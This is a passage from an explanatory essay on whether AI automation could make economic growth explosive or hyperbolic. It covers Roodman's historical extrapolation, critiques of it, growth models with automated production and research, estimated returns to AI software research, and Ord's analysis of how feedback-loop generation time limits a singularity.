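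The projected date of the singularity depends only moderately on the early data. Shifting all the figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for ancient times, gives medians between 2043 and 2050. Including rough figures back to a million BC gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are by decade or by year. The most recent data make a larger difference. When Roodman ended the preferred series in 2000 instead of 2019, the median was 2031, sixteen years earlier.

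This is because growth has fallen short of the curve. Without the shocks, a $B$ of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 imply growth of about 9 percent a year in 2026, three times the actual rate. The opposite happened during industrialisation, when output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 percent of the simulations based on earlier data. The values since 1990 are all low. The model also does badly with income per person, which accounts for most growth today. The median simulation explodes before 6600 BC when the model is fitted to that series, and in 2175 when it is fitted to population alone.

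Roodman does not expect infinite output. The equation assumes that innovations arrive in infinitely small steps and spread instantly, but real ones take time to adopt. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of equation to AI software and proves that, in its model, any fixed delay in the feedback prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. Even with the delay, growth remains faster than exponential. Roodman's equation also leaves out energy, natural resources and people's reactions to a changing world. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

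Roodman concludes from the exercise, partly on theoretical grounds, that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology and labour grow at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output feeds back into every input, steady growth essentially disappears. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling all four inputs quadruples output to four units, as in the textbook formula. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, which triples every input in the next generation and multiplies output by nine, to 36.

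### From twenty years to two weeks

Roodman's estimate also shows how large the economy would have to become before it doubled in weeks. The doubling time is proportional to $y^{-B}$. Cutting it from 20 years to two weeks is a reduction by a factor of 522, so the economy has to grow by a factor of

$$522^{\,1/0.55} \approx 87{,}000$$

which takes a little over sixteen doublings. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 13.7, the third 9.3, and all of them, continued without end, add up to 63 years. Starting from today's pace thus puts the singularity around 2090 instead of 2047, because the actual economy has fallen so far behind the fitted curve.

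| $B$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Growth in size before two-week doublings | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (annual data since 1950) | 74 percent | 2.1 million times | 78 |
| 0.55 (preferred) | 68 percent | 87,000 times | 63 |
| 0.63 (data from a million BC, by decade since 1950) | 65 percent | 21,000 times | 57 |
| 1 (Kremer's simple model) | 50 percent | 520 times | 40 |

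On the preferred estimate, the economy would be about 40 times today's size when it reached the pace of explosive growth, doubling every 2.6 years, and the singularity would then be eight years away. Two-week doublings would begin only about six weeks before the singularity, where the equation is least believable, with the economy 87,000 times today's size. The extrapolation therefore supports a return to faster growth much better than it supports doubling within weeks, even before considering whether the planet could power an economy that large.

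### Did growth accelerate before industry?

All of this depends on growth having accelerated over thousands of years, but the studies that find this acceleration share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the overlap. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas for the period before 1500. DeLong combined Maddison's income figures with Kremer's population series, which comes largely from the same atlas. Roodman also uses the atlas, and fills gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

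In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examines the original sources, including archaeological data that economists had apparently not analysed before. He finds very little evidence that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and the most reliable data series count weakly against it. He also argues that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in growth before industry, and that the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when newer data are used for one of its key parameters. For these reasons, he thinks a one-off modern transition fits the evidence at least as well.

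Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to size means a $B$ of exactly 1, but any $B$ above zero leads to a singularity, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. As with Hanson's fits, Roodman also objected that the essay doesn't state how the errors behave.

Roodman is right that rejecting a $B$ of 1 does not rule out a singularity, but the early data are too poor to settle the wider question. When Garfinkel estimated $B$ from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both plain exponential growth and substantial acceleration. Most of the reliable evidence for acceleration therefore comes from the few centuries before 1960. Garfinkel suspects that one-off events contributed to that acceleration, such as the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which fed a surge in population.

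### The loop breaks

Growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, whatever happened before 1700. Slate Star Codex's *1960* shows the world economy's doubling time falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but the trend broke around 1960. According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from around 6 percent to 3.5 percent. With a $B$ of 0.55, three doublings would have roughly tripled the rate, to about 19 percent.

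Growth has paused before, and Roodman allows that the current slowdown could be another pause lasting a century or so. But the earlier pauses had different causes. World population stagnated or shrank during the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the early 17th century, then resumed its rise. The recent slowdown in population growth, as Kremer stresses, came from rising incomes. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. This fall in births as incomes rise, known as the demographic transition, breaks the feedback loop because more output no longer leads to more people.

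Societies still turn output into ideas by paying for research, and Roodman's illustrative numbers allow a rough check of whether that is enough to keep growth accelerating. If capital, skills and population all expand with output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 10 percent. Reworking the US data of Bloom and colleagues, Roodman finds that after such an improvement, research spending must rise by about 4 percent to keep technology growing at the same rate. Output rises by more than that, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If population stays fixed and everything else is unchanged, the same improvement raises output by only about 2.6 percent, so research spending cannot keep pace and growth slows.

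### Extrapolating a trend after its cause has gone

Extrapolating a trend is useful only while the process behind it continues. Before the demographic transition, extra output led to a larger population. Data from that period are evidence, of uncertain strength, that growth can accelerate when output increases all the main inputs to production.

The old data cannot give a date or speed for the next acceleration. The estimated $B$ combines the effect of food on births with the effect of people on ideas. A loop built on something else would have its own $B$ and its own generation time, so neither the 2047 date nor the factor of 87,000 would apply to it. Human generations kept the old loop slow, and the historical record does not show how quickly another kind of loop could run.

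In Cold Takes, Karnofsky treats the historical pattern as supporting evidence for a case that rests mainly on growth theory. If better data showed that past growth had not accelerated in this way, he would find the case somewhat weaker but still accept it. Roodman gives the history more weight. He argues that even a small chance that the accelerating model is right should greatly raise our estimate of the odds of extreme outcomes. That chance depends on whether greater output can again multiply the source of new ideas, as it might if machines could do the work of researchers.

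## What must be true for automation to speed up growth?

In the simplest case, machines can do every job, including building more machines. Output then no longer depends on how many people there are. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, and part of that output is more machines.

### When machines do all the work

Economists write such an economy as

$$Y = AK$$

where $K$ is capital and $A$ is now the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy reinvests a share $s$ of its output, and a fraction $\delta$ of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by $sAK - \delta K$ a year. Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output because the two stay in proportion:

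$$g = sA - \delta$$

If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, $A$ is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. With 5 percent depreciation, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow at an instantaneous rate of about 24 percent a year. This compounds to about 27 percent over a full year, still short of the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. If the same economy reinvested a quarter of its output, roughly what the world invests today, it would grow by only 2 percent a year. Full automation removes the diminishing returns to capital, but the growth rate then depends on $s$ and $A$.

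The formula also shows how productive capital must be for any given doubling time. Doubling in $T$ years takes a growth rate of $\ln 2/T$. If nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything, the growth rate equals $A$, so

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

The left side is the payback time, the time capital takes to produce output worth as much as itself. It can be longer than the doubling time because new machines start producing before the old ones have paid for themselves. If the economy reinvests only a quarter of its output, capital must pay for itself four times as fast.

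| Growth a year | Doubling time | Longest payback time, reinvesting everything | Longest payback time, reinvesting a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 17 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 percent | 3.5 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| about 410,000 percent | 1 month | 6 weeks | 11 days |
| about 6.7 billion percent | 2 weeks | 20 days | 5 days |

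Depreciation tightens these limits, but a rate of 5 percent a year matters only in the slower cases, such as the first row, where it cuts 3.8 years to 3.2. For the economy to double every two weeks, each unit of capital would have to produce 63 times as much as in the example above, even if people consumed nothing. This condition applies to all the capital in the economy, including mines and power stations, not just the fastest factories. According to a technical note by Coefficient Giving, this feedback makes a large takeoff possible, but its size also depends on investment and on whether land, energy or materials run short.

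### Who would save that much?

High investment means that people put off consuming. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what would persuade them to do so. The paper treats growth as the outcome of a market in which people supply savings and technology supplies projects to spend them on. Three equations describe it:

$$r = p + a\,g \qquad r = i\,q \qquad g + n = s\,q$$

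The first gives the real return $r$ that savers demand. People discount the future at a rate $p$, which Hanson put at 3 percent a year. They also see less need to save if they expect to be richer later, so the required return rises with $g$, the growth of consumption per person. Hanson set the strength of that effect, $a$, to 1, so each extra percentage point of growth adds a percentage point to the required return. With these values, growth of 2 percent a year requires a real return of 5 percent. Explosive growth would require about 29 percent, and an economy doubling every two weeks would require about 35 percent a week.

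In the second equation, $q$ is the total return on investment after depreciation, and $i$ is the fraction of that return that investors capture. Others get the rest, for instance by copying an invention. In the third equation, total growth, including population growth $n$, equals $s$, the share of capital that goes into making more capital, times the total return $q$. Capital here includes people's skills.

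Growth depends on the return on the worst project that investors still fund. A technology that makes a few projects hugely profitable does little for growth, because investors compete to be first, starting earlier and spending more until they earn only the normal return. To raise interest rates across the economy, a technology must improve almost every use of capital. Hanson's example of one that wouldn't is free electricity generation. It would have only a small effect on the economy, at least at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity is the cost of transporting it.

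Hanson's other requirement is that investment, on balance, benefits people who did not invest. When growth is very fast, the 3 percent discount rate and population growth hardly matter, so the interest rate and the growth rate are almost equal. Investors earn $iq$ and the economy grows by $sq$, so $s$ must be close to $i$. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, $i$ must be below 1.

For 1995, Hanson assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors captured half the return. That gives a total return of 10 percent and a saving share of 34 percent. With the same preferences and population growth, total growth reaches 14 percent if the saving share is 45 percent and the total return is 32 percent, and 78 percent if the saving share is 49 percent and the total return is 160 percent. Most of the increase in growth has to come from higher returns, since saving soon approaches its limit.

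Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet these conditions quickly. But he estimated that the ratio of $s$ to $i$ rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. If that trend continued, the ratio would be near 100 percent around 2150, which could allow very fast growth. This is weak evidence, because Hanson calculated the ratios from growth rates using these equations, so their rise is mostly another way of describing faster growth. Since 1995, world population growth has fallen from 1.4 percent a year to about 0.9 percent. If income per person still grows by 2 percent a year, the ratio is now 58 percent, further from the threshold than in 1995.

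By the same reasoning, people in the automated economy above, where capital earns 24 percent after depreciation, would reinvest about 90 percent of output if they had Hanson's preferences and the population were constant. The economy would then grow by about 21 percent a year. If $a$ were 2, they would reinvest about 54 percent and growth would be 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek note that automation could also change saving by moving income from wages to capital, whose owners tend to save more, though in some models retirees, who save little, hold most of the capital. They find that, if machines keep getting more productive at a constant percentage rate, falling saving cannot stop growth from accelerating unless people's desire for extra consumption fades quickly enough as they grow richer. A government or company that reinvested its profits regardless of the interest rate would not face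 Hanson's limit.

### How easily must machines replace people?

The usual condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, which does not require machines to be perfect substitutes for workers. Consider again the worker who makes 1 unit with one machine. At an elasticity of one half, that worker never makes more than 2 units, however many machines are added. At an elasticity of 2, the worker makes 4.3 units with ten machines and 266 with a thousand. Output per machine falls toward a quarter of a unit but never below it, so the economy comes to behave like the $AK$ model with $A$ at 0.25.

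Although today's elasticity is no more than one, automation could still speed up growth because it can change which jobs need people. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour may complement each other at any given level of automation, but machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until production depends almost entirely on capital.

The effect of automation on growth also depends on what the machines can make. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines without people, but people must still do a fixed share of the work of making consumer goods. The stock of machines can then grow very fast while consumption lags behind. If capital has a weight of one third in making consumer goods and grows by 24 percent a year, consumption grows by 8 percent. If machines are harder to substitute for people than this example assumes, the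 supply of human labour and its productivity limit consumption, however many machines there are.

Machines that can do all human work do not have to be cheap at first. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, ordinary investment gives each worker more equipment, which raises wages until building robots becomes worthwhile. If capital's weight in production is one third, this happens once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that does one worker's job. For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu use figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 per worker. With that much capital per worker, building such a robot would be worthwhile at any cost below about $850,000, if it wore out no faster than other equipment.

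Much cheaper ones could make growth explosive without any further technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with fixed technology in which investment adds both ordinary capital and digital workers. They find that it grows by more than 30 percent a year if

$$\text{cost per digital worker} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

The cost here is the price of enough computing capacity to do one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about $15,000, assuming that software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that cost, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output would pass the threshold. This is consistent with the payback condition, which at that rate of investment requires capital to pay for itself in about nine months. Cheap digital workers could make such a fast payback possible by adding a lot of labour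 for little capital.

The estimate depends heavily on how much a digital worker costs. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The $15,000 figure also excludes the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each, and if every digital worker needed one, the required investment would rise from 20 percent of output to 83 percent. Falling prices for chips and robots would lower the required investment. In their model, delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce growth only slightly.

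### When technology improves too

So far $A$ has stayed fixed, so growth rises once to a new rate and stays there. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, added technological progress. If $A$ grows at a constant rate $g_A$, the growth rate of output becomes

$$g = g_A + sA - \delta$$

and keeps rising, because $A$ does. They call this a Type I explosion, in which growth increases without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, growth is hyperbolic.

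A Type I explosion can be slow. If the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, capital is initially worth 3.5 years of output, and $A$ improves by 2 percent a year, then growth starts at about 4 percent a year. It reaches 30 percent a year after some 70 years, and output doubles every two weeks after about 280 years.

A fixed input such as land prevents even this continuing acceleration if technology improves at a constant rate. Let production be $Y = AK^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of capital and the remaining weight, $1-\alpha$, belongs to inputs in fixed supply. Long-run growth is then

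$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

because better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent with $\alpha$ at one third. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 percent of the economy. If automation raised $\alpha$ to 0.95, growth would rise to 20 percent.

The economy approaches that rate only in the long run, which could be centuries away. An economy that invests a quarter of its output can sustain 20 percent growth only if its capital is worth just one year of output. Technology improving by 1 percent a year raises the productivity of capital slowly, so if capital is worth 3.5 years of output at the start, growth would be about 3 percent at first, 8 percent after 70 years and 17 percent after 250. Growth would rise sooner if automation itself made capital much more productive.

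### When growth turns hyperbolic

Growth becomes hyperbolic if technology responds strongly enough to the size of the economy. Suppose machines do part of the research, so that ideas grow according to

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto K^{\xi} A^{-\beta}$$

where $\xi$ is the weight of machines in research and $\beta$, as in Jones's equation for ideas, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent, which raises research by $\xi/(1-\alpha)$ percent. Keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes a rise of $\beta$ percent. Technology therefore speeds up if

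$$\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

This is Trammell and Korinek's condition for hyperbolic growth. Aghion et al. and Davidson reach the same inequality in different notation. When machines do all the research, it is also equivalent to the increasing-returns condition that Erdil and Besiroglu give as the first of their three reasons to expect explosive growth. If $\beta$ is 3, the rough value from Bloom et al.'s US data, whether the condition holds depends heavily on how much of production machines can do.

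| Machines' weight in production, $\alpha$ | Machines' weight in research, $\xi$ | $\xi/(1-\alpha)$ | Above 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | no |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | no |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | on the threshold |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 8 | yes |

The first row is Davidson's estimate for today's economy, where about 40 percent of income goes to capital. On these figures, automating nearly all production is enough even if people still do much of the research, but automating research alone isn't. Aghion and colleagues read $\alpha$ and $\xi$ as the fractions of tasks that machines do, so their result allows a singularity without full automation. In their example, both fractions are one half, which is enough only because $\beta$ is also one half, far below the estimate for the US economy.

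Their published proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a shorter proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The inequality is sound, but it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than that, growth in Aghion and colleagues' model explodes only if machines do every task. Davidson puts limited weight on the thresholds for this reason.

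The inequality also depends on the semi-endogenous theory of growth, in which a shortage of researchers limits technological progress. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that, in this theory, automating enough of both production and research makes growth hyperbolic. In rival theories, competition between firms or limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once keep technology improving at a steady rate. If production is fully automated and no fixed input limits it, growth still accelerates in those theories, but as a Type I explosion.

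Even an economy that grows hyperbolically can be far from doubling within weeks. *Data-Driven Automation* points out that growth is explosive whenever $A$ rises as any positive power of output. With full automation and $\beta$ at 3, that power is one fifth in the model above, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 15 percent. An economy that already doubled every 2.6 years would take about twenty years to reach a doubling time of two weeks, and it would have to become about 1.5 billion times larger. If research draws on a fixed share of output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's version, it would have to become about 20 million times larger. An economy would probably meet other limits long before reaching either size.

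The calculation changes if some inputs improve much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition, based on how strongly each input that can be accumulated speeds up the accumulation of the others. Applying this condition requires five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises with AI capabilities and how much those capabilities improve with computing power and data.

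### From 16 years to 13 months

Hanson had already shown how sensitive such models are to their numbers. His 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* separates computers from other capital because their price falls much faster. Human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. These add up to less than one, which builds in diminishing returns. Steady growth is then

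$$g = \frac{g_A + h\,n + m\,c}{0.5 - m}$$

where $h$ is the weight of human labour, $m$ the weight of computers, $n$ population growth and $c$ the rate at which computer prices fall. With general technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent and computer prices halving every two years, the economy grows by 4.3 percent and doubles every 16 years. If computers then take over all human work, $h$ falls to zero and $m$ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

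Nearly all of that jump comes from assuming that computers keep getting cheaper at the same rate. If their prices stopped falling, growth after full automation would be about 4.3 percent, no faster than before. If prices halved every 2.5 years, the recent rate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, growth would be 37 percent. Keeping some jobs for people matters less. If people still did a fifth of what they used to do, measured by labour's weight in production, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

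The most dramatic result comes from a variation in which technology improves through experience. In this version, general technology rises with everything the economy has ever produced, and computer prices fall with every computer ever made. Hanson chose the strength of both effects so that the economy again started out doubling every 16 years. Growth becomes

$$g = \frac{h\,n}{0.27 - 9.1\,m}$$

Moving a small amount of work from people to computers, so that $h$ falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and $m$ rises from 0.02 to 0.029, reduces the denominator from about 0.09 to less than 0.01. The doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. If $h$ falls to 0.24, the denominator turns negative, so steady growth is no longer possible and growth keeps accelerating. In the version with fixed rates of progress, lowering $h$ to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

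The economy is so sensitive because the values Hanson chose put it close to the threshold. They imply that computers get 46 percent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles, and this learning effect produces the factor of 9.1. The effect would be smaller if they got only 23 percent cheaper. If the learning exponent were 0.5 instead of Hanson's 0.89, computers would have to take over nearly half of people's share of production before steady growth ended. The model supports the claim that automation can tip an economy into acceleration, but it doesn't show that the tipping point is near. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates of progress because it was more conservative. Both versions assume that new machines can be used immediately and never wear out.

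### A one-time rise or continuing acceleration

Whether growth settles at a new rate or keeps accelerating depends on how much machines can do and on how technology responds.

| What machines can do | Technology | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks, with people essential for the rest | Steady progress | Temporary surge, then back to the old rate |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | No other progress | One-time rise if automation speeds up |
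| All production | No progress | One-time change, to $sA-\delta$ |
| All production, with a fixed input such as land | Steady progress | One-time rise |
| All production, with no fixed input | Steady progress | Continuing acceleration, finite at every date |
| Enough of production and research to satisfy the inequality | Faster as the economy grows | Continuing, hyperbolic acceleration |

The first two rows describe partial automation when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Each newly automated task lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain. In Aghion and colleagues' model, automation alone can sustain steady growth if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, automating 1 percent of them a year gives 2 percent growth, and automating 5 percent gives 10 percent. Davidson notes that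 capital must accumulate fast enough to equip all these tasks, so growth cannot stay above $sA-\delta$, the investment rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. With capital worth 3.5 years of output, that limit is 24 percent even if the economy reinvests everything. Jones and Tonetti find that, in a model fitted to past automation, tasks that are hard to substitute make growth accelerate very slowly.

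Growth can still surge if automation stops at a fixed set of tasks. This is the third of Erdil and Besiroglu's reasons to expect explosive growth, alongside increasing returns and a fast-growing stock of digital workers. They suppose that machines supply practically unlimited input to every automated task, while people divide their labor among the rest. If 10 percent of tasks still need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output ends up 100 times higher. Output would grow 58 percent a year if that increase took ten years, and more than 30 percent a year if it took up to about seventeen. If a quarter of tasks still need people, output rises only 16-fold, enough for about a decade of 30 percent growth.

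This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited input. If machines supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. A surge of this kind would therefore first require vastly more computing capacity or much more efficient software.

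## Can automated research keep raising the growth rate?

AI research may be among the first kinds of skilled work that machines take over completely, because it happens mostly on computers and its results are fairly easy to measure. Better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve the software again. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its result an intelligence explosion.

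### The research equation with machines in it

In Jones's equation, ideas grow at the rate $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, and two things slow progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, which $\lambda$ allows for, and new ideas get harder to find, which $\beta$ measures. Economists usually put $\lambda$ at 1 or below. If $\lambda$ is one half, doubling that rate takes four times as many researchers.

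Automation makes the number of researchers depend on the research itself. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $C$ the computing power it runs on. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, the effective number of researchers is $CA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto (CA)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Doubling $A$ now raises the output of research by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ and makes the next ideas $2^{\beta}$ times harder to find. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic, but if $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows. Equivalently, growth is hyperbolic when the returns ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. The calculation holds $C$ constant because chip factories take years to build, so any acceleration comes from software alone.

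A ratio below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one leading company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a day's research work takes about half a million. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, that is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

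Suppose this jump raises the pace of research tenfold, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 1. If software was doubling every four and a half months before the jump, it then improves a thousandfold in about nine months. By then the pace has fallen to two and a half times the original and is still falling. Automated research can therefore bring years of progress forward without permanently raising the growth rate.

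The model also assumes that software quality converts directly into research labour. That is reasonable for improvements that let the same chips run more copies of an AI. Improvements that make each system smarter are harder to fit in, and Chan and colleagues call their assumption about them potentially questionable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the mathematics of these loops, argues that the standard model describes an explosion of labour but does not model an actual explosion of intelligence.

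### How strong is the loop?

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so $r$ is about 1.39. New ideas get harder to find in software, but much more slowly than in the US economy as a whole, where $\beta$ is roughly 3 and $r$, with $\lambda$ at 1, is about a third.

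With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast. Software quality would then double every two weeks, the pace Hanson forecast for the whole economy.

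The result is sensitive to both exponents, as the table shows. Each row starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76 percent | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82 percent | 23 months |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | just over 100 percent | never |
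| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 400 percent | never |

The second and third rows matter because a $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated work would make the gain less than double. If the true value is 1 and $\beta$ stays as estimated, the loop narrowly fails to sustain itself. If the estimated ratio between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is more reliable than the separate estimates, the loop still accelerates, but more slowly.

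The estimates of $r$ may be too high because the data come from years when computing power was also growing very fast. Some methods work best at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on having more chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

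The statistical uncertainty is also large. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1. The method counts people who publish papers as a stand-in for research labour, so the result also depends on which papers are assigned to each field. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, but this calculation applies them to much faster growth.

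A slower starting pace would also delay the dates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, half the pace that Chan and colleagues assume, although this measure leaves out gains in what models can do. Starting from the slower pace would put the tenfold speed-up almost three years away instead of 17 months.

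AI research also needs chips for experiments, which the equation above leaves out. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software cannot explode on its own if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and automated research might discover better ways to do so. Either way, $r$ must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot become more efficient without limit.

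### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

The feedback loop does not have to rely on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one can speed up the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The paper combines these technological loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more investment and research.

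In one simulation, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. It may seem odd that such a small share could matter. A simplified version with only two sectors, software and hardware, helps to explain it. Let the amount of AI labour be software quality multiplied by the computing power that a fixed budget buys. Progress in either sector then adds to the labour available in both, and growth accelerates if

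$$f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H > 1$$

where $f_S$ and $f_H$ are the weights of machines in software and hardware research and $r_S$ and $r_H$ are the returns ratios. Chips appear to have a high ratio. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, research effort on chips doubled about four times from the early 1970s while chip density doubled about twenty times, which suggests an $r_H$ near 5. Automating 5 percent of chip research would then contribute 0.25 to the sum. If software's own ratio were 0.8, software research would fizzle out by itself, but together the two would reach 1.05, just enough to accelerate.

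The figure of 5 is probably too high. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and that the ratio for labour alone is lower. The formula also assumes that machines and people substitute for each other fairly easily, so tasks that still need people do not hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues read the paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek as showing that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if automation advances fast enough.

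Adding sectors makes it easier for the loop to sustain itself, but it also brings in slower steps. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction before anyone can use them. In the equations so far, every improvement takes effect immediately.

### How long does one turn of the loop take?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time needed to complete the loop once. This ranges from seconds for changes to the tools and instructions around an AI model, to months for better training, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines. Ord shows that generation time determines whether a singularity is possible.

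Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th loop and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement made in it. Ord proves that $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The total improvement can become infinite by a given date only if the loops shorten so quickly that infinitely many finish before then, and their improvements add up without bound. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish by that date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however large the gain per loop.

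| Length of successive loops | Improvement in each loop | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Squares the current level | No |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | Doubles the current level | No |
| 2 years, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | Adds the same amount | Yes, after 4 years |
| 2 years, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | Adds half as much as the last | No, the level stays below a ceiling |
| Halves until it reaches 2 weeks | Doubles the current level | No, it ends up doubling every 2 weeks |

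In the second row, the loops keep getting shorter without limit, but not fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty. The four-year case follows an example that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three.

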